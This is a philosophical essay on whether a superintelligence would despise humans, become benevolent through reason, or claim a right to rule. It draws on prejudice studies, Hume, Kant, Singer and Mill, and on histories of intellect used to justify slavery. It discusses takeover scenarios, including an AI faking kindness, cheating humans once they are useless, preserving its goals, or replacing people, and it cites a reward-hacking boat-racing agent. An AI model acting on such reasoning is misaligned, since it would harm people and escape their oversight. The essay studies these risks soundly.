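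Participants saw groups as colder when they thought those groups were competing with others for jobs, power or resources. If a superior being had emotions like ours, its attitude might depend on whether it saw humans as harmless or as rivals for land and electricity. That is a big assumption, because the model describes how humans judge other humans.

Pity can accompany very bad treatment, so a superior being that pitied us might still treat us badly. Fiske and colleagues point out that Europeans justified colonialism, and Americans justified slavery, by describing their victims as warm and simple people who needed the guidance of a superior culture.

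### Are intelligent people more prejudiced?

Psychologists have long suspected that more intelligent people are less prejudiced, the opposite of what we might expect if intelligence bred contempt for others. In 1950, Theodor Adorno and his colleagues concluded that the most ethnocentric people were, on average, less intelligent than the least ethnocentric (quoted in Onraet, 2015).

Hodson and Busseri (2012), in *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes*, tested this with two British studies that followed people from childhood, one of people born in a single week of March 1958 and the other of people born in a single week of April 1970. The 15,874 participants took intelligence tests at age 10 or 11. At 30 or 33, they answered five questions about race, such as whether they would mind a family of a different race moving in next door.

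Children with lower intelligence scores tended to express more racism as adults, even after the researchers allowed for education and social class. The effects were small, ranging from −0.07 for women in the older group to −0.25 for women in the younger one. An effect of −0.25 means that people one standard deviation above average in intelligence (about 15 IQ points) were, on average, a quarter of a standard deviation below average in racism. In three of the four groups, socially conservative attitudes accounted for nearly all of the effect. Less intelligent children were more likely to become adults who wanted stiffer sentences and traditional roles for women, and adults with these views expressed more racism.

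Hodson and Busseri found a similar pattern in the United States. Among 254 people with the same amount of education, those who were worse at abstract reasoning were more prejudiced against gay people, according to Live Science's *Low IQ & Conservative Beliefs Linked to Prejudice*. The article warns against applying such averages to individuals. Men are taller than women on average, but a randomly chosen man may be shorter than a randomly chosen woman. The warning applies even more strongly to racism and intelligence, because the height difference between the sexes is far larger than any of these effects.

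The results also depend on which groups people are judging. The American National Election Studies survey of 2012, with a representative sample of 5,914 people, covered a much wider range of groups. People who did badly on a short vocabulary test were more prejudiced against groups that Americans regard as liberal and unconventional, such as gay people. Those who did well were more prejudiced against groups that Americans regard as conservative and conventional and whose members chose to join, such as Christian fundamentalists. Overall, the two ends of the scale showed about equal amounts of bias, but against different people. (A vocabulary test is a rough measure of intelligence, since it also reflects schooling.)

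So more intelligent people don't seem to be more prejudiced in general, but they still have prejudices. These surveys bear only indirectly on contempt for lesser minds, because they measured dislike of racial, religious and political groups, which can come from fear or envy as well as contempt. None of them covered what intelligent people think of people less intelligent than themselves.

### The anthill

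Stephen Hawking's anthill has become a standard illustration of indifference. In the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), Elon Musk replaced the hydroelectric scheme with a new road. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, concludes that nearly all careful accounts of superintelligence reject the hostile machines of films such as *The Terminator* and attribute any harm to indifference.

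The way people treat animals gives only limited support to the claim that the more a being surpasses others in intelligence, the less it will care about them. People often draw this claim from the anthill analogy, along with the point that harm doesn't require malice.

Suppose the road builders in England had found great crested newts instead of ants. The law protects these newts and their breeding places, so the builders would need a licence and might have to move the newts before starting work. Rats are far more intelligent than newts, but the same builders could legally poison them. People protect newts because they worry about losing them altogether, and nobody worries that rats will die out. This is only slightly reassuring, since conservationists care more about the survival of a population than about any particular newt. A superintelligence with the same policy towards humans might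 be satisfied with maintaining a breeding population.

People's treatment of whales changed a great deal in the twentieth century, although the gap in intelligence between people and whales stayed the same. Whalers killed nearly three million whales over the century, but in 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling. By then whales had become scarce, industry had found substitutes for their oil, and many people had heard recordings of humpbacks singing and had joined campaigns to save them. Beliefs about intelligence probably played a part too, since some campaigners were impressed by evidence that whales were intelligent.

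The way people treat pets and farm animals is also hard to reconcile with the claim. People buy toys for hamsters and bury goldfish in the garden. They kill more than a billion pigs a year for meat, although pigs do well on many of the same tests of learning and memory as dogs.

The psychologists Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan examined this inconsistency in *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less* (2016). When they asked people about animals in the abstract, intelligence considerably affected how much moral concern people thought an animal deserved. They then told participants about the intelligence of an invented animal, a tapir or a pig. Evidence of intelligence increased concern for the invented animal and the tapir, but not for the pig. The obvious explanation is that the participants came from a culture that eats pigs, whereas caring more about the tapir would not have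 required them to give anything up.

People may also change their view of an animal's mind to suit what they want to do with it. In a 2012 study, Brock Bastian and colleagues showed meat-eaters a picture of a cow or a sheep. Those who read that the animal was going to an abattoir thought it had less of a mind than those who read that it would spend its days grazing. A superintelligence's treatment of humans might likewise depend more on what it wanted from them than on how stupid it thought they were. It might not need to belittle them first, however, because belittling an animal mainly helps people who would otherwise feel guilty about eating it.

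The anthill analogy also conflates how far apart two minds are with how simple the lesser one is, though either could affect concern. Many people doubt that ants feel anything, and that may be why they don't mind destroying an anthill. But if a being a thousand times more intelligent than us appeared tomorrow, our toothaches would hurt as much as they do today, even though the gap between us and the most intelligent being would have grown enormously. A superintelligence that cared about suffering would have the same reason to care about ours as a less intelligent being would.

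A better test would compare how people of differing intelligence treat the same animals. Catharine Gale and colleagues published one in the *BMJ* in 2007, using data on 8,170 British people born in 1970. Those with higher IQs at the age of 10 were more likely to say they were vegetarian at 30. The odds were 38 per cent higher for each additional 15 points or so, or 20 per cent higher after the researchers allowed for education and social class. If a wider gap in intelligence made people care less about animals, we would expect the opposite. But the study isn't strong evidence that intelligence makes people kinder to animals, because some people give up meat for their health, and a third of those who called themselves vegetarian said they ate fish or chicken. The differences in intelligence among people are also much smaller than the difference between a person and a cow.

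### Contempt without feelings

On Mason's account, a being without emotions could not have contempt for anyone, because contempt requires feeling something. Roseman (2018), in *Rejecting the Unworthy*, also treats contempt as an emotion, made up of thoughts that another is unworthy, feelings of revulsion, and characteristic bodily changes, expressions, behaviour and goals. A machine without feelings could still have some of these components. It could classify humans as unworthy, aim to exclude them from decisions and act on that aim. This would be contempt in the plainer sense of ranking others as low and therefore withholding regard from them.

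Human contempt can also be cold. In a later commentary, Mason writes that it lasts longer than basic emotions and may mute emotional responses to the person despised. Bell describes a passive form of contempt, in which one person treats another as almost beneath notice. On Mason's reading, Nietzsche thought the strong would not feel contempt at all, because they don't take other people seriously enough. If he was right, a being vastly superior to us would be more likely to ignore us than to despise us.

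Passive contempt and indifference can look the same from outside, but different things would change them. Contempt depends on a ranking, and evidence can sometimes correct a ranking. A manager who looks down on a junior clerk may change his mind when he learns that she wrote a report he praised. An indifferent being has not ranked anyone, so humans could not change its attitude by proving their intelligence. They would have to affect something it already cared about.

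Often it would not matter to humans whether a being that harmed them had feelings. A family whose village is flooded for a reservoir loses its home whether the engineer despised them, felt nothing or was a machine. But whether the harm is also an insult depends on what the being knew or felt. People who shrug when a vending machine keeps their coins may be furious when a shopkeeper pockets their change, because the shopkeeper knows what he is doing to them. People may also feel insulted when nobody has insulted them, as when a language model produces a scornful sentence without feeling scorn.

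Contempt might even be safer for humans than indifference. In Godard's film *Contempt*, Camille withdraws from Paul, and a being that despised humans and needed nothing from them might also go elsewhere. A being that had no opinion of humans but had a use for the land they lived on would be much more dangerous.

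## Whether greater understanding brings benevolence

A being that understood far more than humans might also understand why it should treat them well. Many people seem to expect this. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett found that participants expected an AI system to be more moral when it was described as highly intelligent. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) records a similar argument from history, that humans became less violent and more inclusive as they advanced, so a superintelligence should be kinder still.

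Nobody can extend that trend to machines without some idea of what caused it. The most hopeful explanation is that intelligence leads to moral knowledge, and it has four premises:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent being would discover them.
3. Whoever grasps them is moved to act on them.
4. They include a duty to protect less intelligent beings.

If any of these is false, the argument fails, though a superintelligence might still be kind for some other reason.

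### Who accepts the premises

David Hume and Immanuel Kant disagreed about whether reason can move anyone to act. Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that beliefs move nobody without a desire. On this view, a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched makes no mistake in reasoning. Hume traced morality to human feelings such as sympathy, so a being without those feelings could know every fact about us and still not care what happens to us.

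Kant thought morality binds every rational being, whatever it wants. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he imagines a man whose prince threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against an honest man. The threatened man may not be sure he would refuse, but he knows he could, because he knows he ought to. Kant took this as evidence that awareness of duty can lead a person to act even against his love of life.

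Even so, Kant's support for the hopeful argument is doubtful. He thought rational people often fail to do their duty, and he distinguished moral reason from cleverness. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he wrote that even a nation of devils could organise a state so long as they were intelligent, so he accepted that beings could be intelligent without being good.

Modern philosophers are divided too. J. L. Mackie, in *Ethics* (1977), denied that objective values exist. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among those who specialise in the nature of morality, 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and 26 per cent leaned the other way. These specialists were more evenly split on moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do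 something necessarily has some reason or motive to do it, with 41 per cent in favour and 45 per cent against.

The hopeful argument depends on both realism and internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent of these specialists would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

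There is a good case that intelligence helps with moral knowledge. Dung reports that the philosopher Peter Railton suggests learning what matters morally and learning about the rest of the world depend on each other. Railton's support for this includes evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, engineers might not be able to remove a highly intelligent system's moral sensitivity without damaging its other abilities. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that because humans can ask whether their goals make sense, a superintelligence should be able to do so too, and should then notice that producing paperclips is not worth devoting a universe to.

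Dung accepts that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no motive to replace that goal with a better one, because doing so would usually mean fewer paperclips. The orthogonality thesis is about goals, so skill in moral reasoning doesn't contradict it.

People do revise their final goals, however, so Dung has to explain why a machine would be different. He suggests that the true final goals of humans may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is not very convincing, since hunger strikers have starved to death for causes that somebody persuaded them to support. His better answer is that humans and AI systems may differ because developers train many AI systems to maximise a score, which has nothing to do with what the system might conclude on reflection. One system trained on a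 boat-racing game learned to collect points by going round in circles without finishing the race, and greater skill at the game would only have made it better at doing this.

Dung admits that this evidence comes from narrow tasks. It is an open question whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of real problems while pursuing an arbitrary score, and Railton's suggestion may be right about such systems. A machine that advises people on divorces and cancer treatment has to be sensitive to what matters to them, but a con man needs the same sensitivity to choose his victims.

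Internalism, the view that moral judgement always motivates, seems to offer a way round this difficulty. The mathematician Olle Häggström has pointed out that if internalism is true, and there are moral truths that a superintelligence can know, then a superintelligence must have some motive to be moral. Dung replies with the example of an amoralist, perhaps a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice on keeping promises but feels no inclination to keep his own. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that he sincerely judges that he ought to keep his promises. They say that he lacks the concept or is only using the word "ought" as other people use it.

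Likewise, a machine might say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism allows for this and implies only that the machine was not making a genuine moral judgement, which, as Dung says, "is not comforting".

The hopeful argument therefore uses "grasp" in two ways. In one sense, grasping a moral truth just means being able to work out the right answer. Intelligence probably helps with that, but the answer need not motivate anyone. In the other sense, grasping a moral truth includes being moved by it, and nobody has shown that intelligence is enough for that. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might not be normal in the required way, or might have a stronger opposing motive.

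### Do ethics professors behave better?

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have tested whether ethics professors behave better than their colleagues. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), they surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments on eight topics, including voting, charity, eating meat and keeping in touch with one's mother. They could check some of the answers against what the professors did.

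Sixty per cent of the ethicists thought it morally bad to eat mammals regularly, compared with 19 per cent of the professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten a mammal at their last evening meal, compared with 45 per cent of those outside philosophy, a difference that could be due to chance. Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent emails that appeared to come from students, and each group answered about 60 per cent of them. Ethicists did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any of the eight matters.

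In an earlier paper, *Do Ethicists Steal More Books?* (2009), Schwitzgebel reported that obscure recent books on ethics, which mostly philosophers would borrow, were about 50 per cent more likely to be missing from academic libraries than similar books on other areas of philosophy.

These studies are weaker evidence about a superintelligence than they may seem. Everyone already knows that library books should be returned, so expertise in ethics gives no special insight into the matter. The result about meat is stronger evidence, because the ethicists had reached a different moral conclusion from most other professors yet ate similar dinners. An internalist can say that the ethicists had a motive to avoid meat but that their appetite was stronger. That may be true, but a motive too weak to overcome a taste for meat would not offer humans much protection.

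### Singer's escalator

Peter Singer makes a better case for the power of reason. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he compares reasoning to an escalator that may carry people further than they meant to go. A man who wants to justify his conduct to the rest of his tribe has to give reasons that the others could accept, so he has to treat his own interests as counting no more than theirs. He will then find it hard to explain why only his tribe's interests should count. Plato proposed that Greeks at war should stop enslaving other Greeks and burning their houses, but he was content for them to keep doing this to foreigners. Anyone who accepts Plato's reasons can ask why they should apply only to Greeks. Singer thinks the same question eventually leads to concern for animals.

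Singer also helped test whether such arguments change what people do. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Brad Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,332 students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video and then joined a 50-minute discussion. The researchers obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them. Among students who had studied the ethics of meat, the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while among those who had studied charity it stayed at 52 per cent.

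When the same three researchers repeated the lesson with other students, adding film of factory farms made no detectable difference to the students' opinions. This suggests that the earlier effect didn't come just from students being upset by the video. The findings support Singer, although students still ate a lot of meat after the fall of seven percentage points.

It is less clear that arguments like these explain the larger changes in history. *Are intelligent agents more ethical* (2025) replies to the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks ethics improves with intelligence. According to the essay, people have mostly extended moral concern where the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and principle has played only a modest part. For example, most people have heard the moral objections to factory-farmed chicken, but they choose what to buy mainly by price. Whether AI systems go on caring about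 humans might similarly depend on how much trouble humans are to them.

The historical record of intellectuals is also mixed. Dung reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that very few great scientists of the last century supported the Nazis. But the Nazis had driven many of the best scientists in Germany out of their jobs for being Jewish, and two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic supporters. Eight of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates.

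Singer's argument also works only on someone who already has some reason to consider others. The man in his tribe has to justify himself because he lives with people who can question him, and he probably cares about some of them. Consistency gives him a reason to care about more people, but it gives no reason to care to a machine that cares about nobody. Such a machine could treat all humans as raw material and be perfectly consistent. Even people who do care can become consistent by extending their concern or by narrowing it. Someone who sees no relevant difference between dogs and pigs could stop eating pigs or start eating dogs.

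### Feeling another's pain

The philosopher David Pearce thinks that a mind which doesn't care about suffering has failed to understand it. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, he argues that a mind understands something only as well as it can represent it. Minds have formal properties, which an IQ test can measure, and subjective ones, such as what it is like to be in pain. A sociopath knows that his victim suffers but represents her suffering very poorly.

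Pearce contrasts him with people who have mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see somebody else touched. A "full-spectrum" superintelligence would have a far more powerful form of this ability and would feel everyone's pain as its own. It would also be free of the illusion that the world centres on oneself, which Pearce thinks evolved because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Selfishness would then be an intellectual error that a good enough intellect would correct.

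Pearce is surely right that much cruelty depends on a failure of imagination. But knowing what a feeling is like is different from wanting it to stop. A woman who gets migraines knows what her rival for a job is feeling when he has one on the morning of the interview, and she may still be pleased. Understanding can even help someone be cruel, since a torturer who can vividly imagine what hurts is better at causing pain.

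People with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain injury, can recognize even their own pain without minding it, and sometimes smile when pricked with a pin. Pearce could answer that these patients don't feel the unpleasantness of pain, and that a full-spectrum mind would.

If a superintelligence felt the full unpleasantness of our pain and wanted the feeling to end, it could either help us or stop looking. Daniel Batson and colleagues studied this choice in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981). They had 44 students watch a young woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, and offered them the chance to take her place. The researchers led some students to believe that Elaine shared their values and interests, and others to believe that she didn't. They also told some students that they could leave after watching two of the shock trials, and others that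 they would have to watch them all.

| Students who were told that Elaine was | Took her place when they could leave | Took her place when they had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| unlike them | 18% | 64% |
| like them | 91% | 82% |

Most of the students who thought Elaine was unlike them helped only when they couldn't get away from the sight of her. Batson concluded that they wanted to end their own distress, while the students who thought she was like them wanted to end hers. Each of the four groups had only about eleven people, so the percentages are rough. But the experiment illustrates how a mind could be upset by our suffering without wanting to help us for our own sake, and a superintelligence might not think we were much like it.

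In the comments below Pearce's argument, G Gordon Worley III raises another objection, suggesting that humans feel empathy because they use the same mental machinery to understand themselves and others, and that a superintelligence might not work this way. Another commenter, algekalipso, defends Pearce by distinguishing full-spectrum intelligence from the power to affect the world. An unconscious AI could still take over the world, he says, but it would not understand every point of view and so would not be full-spectrum. This distinction preserves Pearce's claim but makes it much less reassuring, since humans would still need a reason to expect the AI in charge to be full-spectrum.

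### Kindness that pays

A machine might also treat people well without any moral insight, because it gains by doing so. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) examine three ways greater intelligence might improve behaviour, and find each insufficient or unlikely unless people design the system with care.

The most direct reason a more intelligent being might be benevolent is self-interest. People often cooperate because others can watch, reward and punish them. Joshua Fox's article *Benevolence* argues that this works only when the parties have roughly equal power, since a far more intelligent machine would not care about human rewards or punishments. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) describes a talk in which Fox used the example of horses. Farmers had good reason to feed their horses while they needed them to pull ploughs.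 The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915, but only about three million by 1960, after the spread of cars and tractors.

Self-interest might also lead an agent to acquire a lasting disposition to be kind. A shopkeeper who is honest by nature can win customers' trust by letting them see it, and doesn't have to worry about being caught like one who is honest only when watched. But becoming kind benefits the agent only if others can tell real kindness from a good imitation and their trust is useful. A superintelligence might be able to fake kindness perfectly, and a sufficiently powerful one would not need anybody's trust.

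A machine that begins by cooperating for gain might still come to value human welfare for its own sake. Fox attributes the idea of such a moral shift to Kant, but thinks the shift unlikely in a very powerful AI system, which would have reason to preserve its existing goals.

Cannon agrees that people should not count on machines becoming benevolent by themselves, but he thinks Fox dismisses the possibility too quickly. He notes that humans and even existing programs have competing goals, whose balance changes with circumstances. This is a good point, since a mind with many goals has no single one to protect, though the balance could shift away from humans as easily as towards them. Cannon also doubts that a machine could succeed at winning chess games or curing cancer if it destroyed the setting that makes those goals possible. But a chess machine could keep winning games without humans by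 playing against another machine.

Experiments have found that intelligence helps self-interested people cooperate. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), the economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested students' abstract reasoning, divided them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups, and had the members of each group play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one another. In each round, the players got 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance of another round with the same partner.

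The more and less intelligent groups cooperated at similar rates at first. Over time, the more intelligent groups came close to full cooperation, while cooperation declined in the others. But when the researchers reduced the chance of another round to 50 per cent, intelligence made no difference. The more intelligent students had apparently cooperated more because they were better at seeing what future rounds were worth and at sticking to a strategy, not just because they were nicer.

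A calculation shows why this matters for dealings between unequal parties. Suppose your partner will never cooperate again once you have cheated him. Cheating then pays if

immediate gain > expected number of later rounds × loss in each later round

With a 75 per cent chance of continuing, a player can expect three more rounds on average. If he cheats, he gains 2 points now (50 instead of 48) but loses 23 in each later round (25 instead of 48), or 69 in all, so he does better to cooperate. If one player is a superintelligence that can do almost everything for itself and would get 47.5 points a round without any partner, it still gains 2 points by cheating but loses only 0.5 in each later round, or 1.5 in all. It cheats because it has much less to lose, even though the chance of meeting again has not changed and the machine has become neither crueller nor less intelligent.

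Proto and his colleagues later mixed more and less intelligent students in *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022). The less intelligent students did better than they had among themselves, but the more intelligent ones did worse and used harsher strategies than they did with one another. Even the more intelligent students needed their partners' cooperation to score well.

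In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us, and that they could have no property we were bound to respect.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives a more optimistic answer. It models a greedy AI that is stronger than humans and doesn't share their values. If people can move from one such AI to another, an AI that steals too much loses future income because people leave. Even if they can't leave, they can threaten to produce only what they need to live on, so the AI takes only part of what they make. For example, suppose people would produce a surplus of 100 if the AI took nothing, and one unit less for each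 percentage point it took. If the AI took everything, there would be no surplus, so it would get nothing. It gets the most by taking half, because people then produce a surplus of 50 and it receives 25.

This is a good reply to the claim that a stronger and selfish AI must destroy us, but it depends on humans making something the AI wants and can't get more easily another way. If machines on the same land could produce 200, the AI would do better to take the land. People may be in a stronger position while an AI system is still unsure of winning a conflict. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that such a system has less motive for conflict as well as less chance of success, and that people can reduce the danger further by credibly committing to make cooperation nearly as attractive as victory.

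AI systems might also fail to cooperate even when cooperating would benefit them. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that developers usually train AI agents as if the rest of the world were fixed. Once the agents are in use, other people and systems adjust to them, and what the agents learned no longer applies. Similarly, someone who learned to drive on empty roads might handle the car well but struggle at a busy roundabout. Trivedi and colleagues therefore want developers to test AI systems with partners who adapt to them.

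### Would a correct morality protect us?

A machine that discovered the moral truths and always acted on them would be safe for humans only if those truths favored human interests. Pearce himself doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes in our current guise" to continue existing. He thinks it would never hurt us wantonly, but it might rebuild each of us as "a blissful smart angel". Nell Watson, who expects a moral machine to be much stricter than humans, points out that if animals have the same rights as a human infant, almost everyone is an accomplice to mass killing. A machine that accepted this might conclude that it had to stop us, whether or not it blamed us.

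Some well-known moral theories would permit a machine to replace humans. Suppose that the right action is always the one that produces the most happiness, and that the electricity and land needed to support one person could support a thousand happier digital minds. A machine acting on this theory would replace us without feeling contempt. Nick Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people who accept such a theory could still set aside our own galaxy for humans, because the happiness lost would be tiny compared with the happiness available everywhere else. A machine that strictly maximised happiness would reject this compromise and use our galaxy too.

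Kant's morality seems safer, because it forbids treating any rational being merely as a means, however slowly that being thinks. But Kant also held that we have no direct duties to animals, because they are not rational. Humans would be in a similar position if full moral status required an ability that only superintelligences have. Moral realism doesn't settle which of these theories is true, so someone can be confident that there are moral truths without knowing whether they protect humans.

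A few people think it would be good overall if more advanced sentient beings replaced humanity, a view described in *AI Risk Skepticism*. Dung concedes in a footnote that if human extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. Most people would take the conclusion that our extinction is good as proof of a mistake in the argument, but slave owners were once just as sure that arguments for abolition were mistaken. If a superintelligence told us that morality required our replacement, we would have to decide whether it was right, mistaken or lying, and it would be much better at arguing than we are.

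## Whether superior intelligence gives a right to rule

A being could be correct about what people ought to do without having the right to make them do it. But most of us want the person who knows best to perform the operation or steer the ship, so it might seem natural to put a superintelligence in charge of everything if it knew best about everything.

### Aristotle, Plato and Mill

Aristotle, in *Politics*, argued that whoever can use his mind to foresee what is needed is by nature a master, and that whoever can only carry out the plan with his body is by nature a slave. He thought this arrangement benefited both of them, since one needs hands and the other needs direction. He compared it to the soul's rule over the body, and to human rule over tame animals, which he considered better off for it because people keep them alive. (He doesn't mention what eventually happens to most bullocks.)

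Aristotle did not defend every kind of slavery. Many Greek slaves were prisoners of war, and he conceded that critics of this practice were partly right, because losing a battle doesn't show that anyone is fit to be a slave. He also held that a man is a master because he has a certain character, not because of what he knows. He thought that knowing how to give slaves orders was nothing grand, and that rich men left it to a steward.

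Aristotle defines natural slaves as people who can follow reasoning but can't do any of their own. There are probably few such people, since somebody who can follow a plan for digging a well can usually notice that the well is in the wrong place. Elsewhere in the same book, he says that slaves are human beings and share in reason.

A superintelligence really would have the greater foresight that his argument attributes to masters. But the argument also relies on a common interest between master and slave, and Aristotle remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. A superintelligence with machines to do its work would not need human labor, though people might gain from its foresight.

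In the *Republic*, Plato proposed that philosophers should rule. The idea was new at the time, as Cave (2020) points out in *The Problem with Intelligence*, and it competed with democracy, monarchy and inherited rank. Plato compares a democratic city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has studied navigation, and dismiss the one man who understands the stars as a useless stargazer. Besides having quick minds, his philosophers must train for decades, own no private property, and govern reluctantly because they would rather be doing philosophy, so a brilliant but ambitious machine would not qualify.

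The comparison with a ship leaves out the choice of destination. A navigator may know the way to Corinth better than anyone else aboard, but he has no right to take passengers there if they have paid to go to Rhodes. Plato would reply that philosophers also know which destination is best. His case therefore depends on philosophers knowing what is worth doing, and a mind could be extremely good at working out how to achieve its goals without knowing that.

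John Stuart Mill made a more modest proposal in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He wanted nearly everyone to have a vote, but university graduates, members of the professions and successful employers to have two or more. He argued that when two people with a shared interest in some business disagree, one of them has to give way, and it is a greater injustice if the wiser one does.

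Mill set several limits on this. A person may follow his own opinion in matters that concern only him, however much wiser someone else is. Wealth should not earn extra votes, except as a temporary measure, and the poorest citizen must be able to earn them by passing an examination. The educated must never have enough votes to outweigh everyone else. Suppose a town has 10 graduates and 90 other voters. Eight votes each would give the graduates 80 votes against 90, which Mill could allow, but ten votes each would give them 100 and control of the town. The same limit would apply to a superintelligence and to all its copies together, because Mill applied it to classes as well as individuals.

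He supported the limit because he thought that people whom nobody can resist no longer need to persuade anyone and become too satisfied with their own opinions to listen. This reason applies especially well to very powerful minds. He thought the best position for any group is to be "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason".

*The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) rejects the view of many interpreters that Mill proposed plural voting as a temporary measure to ease the way to equal votes. Mill's own words support this, since he calls equal voting wrong in principle. He was much less sure how to tell who is wiser. He thought it impossible to judge between two individuals, so he used occupation instead, assuming that a banker is likely to be more intelligent than a tradesman because the banker's affairs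 are more complicated.

### The argument in the hands of rulers

Plato recommended a radically new kind of government on the grounds that intellect gives a right to power. Aristotle used the same idea to defend the slavery he saw around him, and Cave's history of the idea contains many more defences of that kind.

For most of the next two thousand years, according to Cave, Europeans justified authority more by God's will or inheritance than by intellect. This began to change in the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted to replace hereditary rulers with men of talent and colonial powers wanted to justify conquest and enslavement. Colonisers treated their superior technology as proof of superior intelligence, then used this claimed superiority to justify taking more land with that technology.

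In the late nineteenth century, the English scientist Francis Galton argued that the poor were poor because they were less intelligent, and that they should have fewer children. American psychologists who shared his views gave intelligence tests to 1.75 million army recruits during the First World War. One of them, Carl Brigham of Princeton, used the results to rank "Nordic" people at the top and Black Americans at the bottom in a 1923 book, which contributed to much stricter immigration laws. After the laws had passed, Brigham admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

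This history is a reason to distrust people who claim a right to rule because of their own intelligence. Those who said they were more intelligent also designed the tests, marked them and benefited from the results. A superintelligence that examined humanity and concluded that humanity needed a ruler would be doing the same, even if its tests might be better. The history does not refute the claim that the wise should rule, since bad people can use a sound argument, and Cave does not think it discredits all research on intelligence.

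Cave also thinks that equating intelligence with dominance makes people more afraid of superintelligence. People who believe their intellect entitles them to rule have reason to fear a greater intellect, because by the same logic it would be entitled to rule them.

### Newton and the next cleverer man

Thomas Jefferson denied that superior intelligence gives anyone a right to rule others. Henri Grégoire, a French bishop who opposed slavery, had sent him a book about the achievements of Black writers. In his reply, *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Henri Gregoire* (1809), Jefferson said he would be glad to see his doubts about Black people's intelligence refuted, but that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights". He added that Isaac Newton's superior understanding didn't make him lord of other people's persons or property.

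Jefferson did not live by this principle. He enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime and freed very few of them. He was also less open to evidence than he had told Grégoire. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Joel Barlow*, written that October to the American poet, he said he had sent the bishop "a very soft answer". He dismissed Grégoire's book as credulous. He suspected that a white neighbour had helped the Black astronomer Benjamin Banneker with his almanacs, and he thought a long letter from Banneker showed a very ordinary mind.

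Jefferson's conduct doesn't weaken his argument about Newton, and his letter to Barlow even supports it. If Black people had needed to prove their intelligence in order to be free, they would have had to prove it to men like Jefferson, who owned slaves and could explain away evidence such as Banneker's almanac. If the right to freedom doesn't depend on talent, no one has to judge whether a person is talented enough to have it.

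Abraham Lincoln, in *Notes Regarding Slavery* (which editors date to 1854, without much evidence), tried to show that the argument from intellect would also justify enslaving slaveholders. If lighter skin entitles white people to enslave Black people, he wrote, then you must be a slave to the first man you meet with fairer skin than yours. If superior intellect entitles them to, then you must be a slave to the first man you meet who is cleverer than you.

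If greater intelligence gave a right to rule the less intelligent, then in a village of 100 people, no two of them equally intelligent, everyone except the most intelligent person could be ruled by someone else. Those 99 people all have a reason to reject the rule.

A slaveholder who defended slavery by comparing the average intelligence of two races would have to explain why a less intelligent white man may own a more intelligent Black man, since averages don't determine which of two individuals is more intelligent. He would do better to follow Aristotle and argue that people may enslave only those who fall below some minimum. A more intelligent person would then have no right to enslave him, as long as he met that minimum. But he would still have to justify setting it below his own intelligence.

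Lincoln's argument is less effective against a superintelligence, because it relies on the fear of meeting somebody cleverer, and the most intelligent being in the world may not expect to. It might still worry about its successor, since developers replace AI systems frequently, and a system that claimed to rule by right of intelligence would have to give up power to a more intelligent one.

Another of Lincoln's arguments doesn't depend on who is more intelligent. In *Fragment on Slavery II*, he writes that an ant will furiously defend a crumb it has dragged to its nest, and that even the least intelligent slave knows his master is wronging him. In the same fragment, he responds to the claim that some men are too ignorant to share in government. He concedes that this may be true, but answers that a system that excludes them will keep them ignorant.

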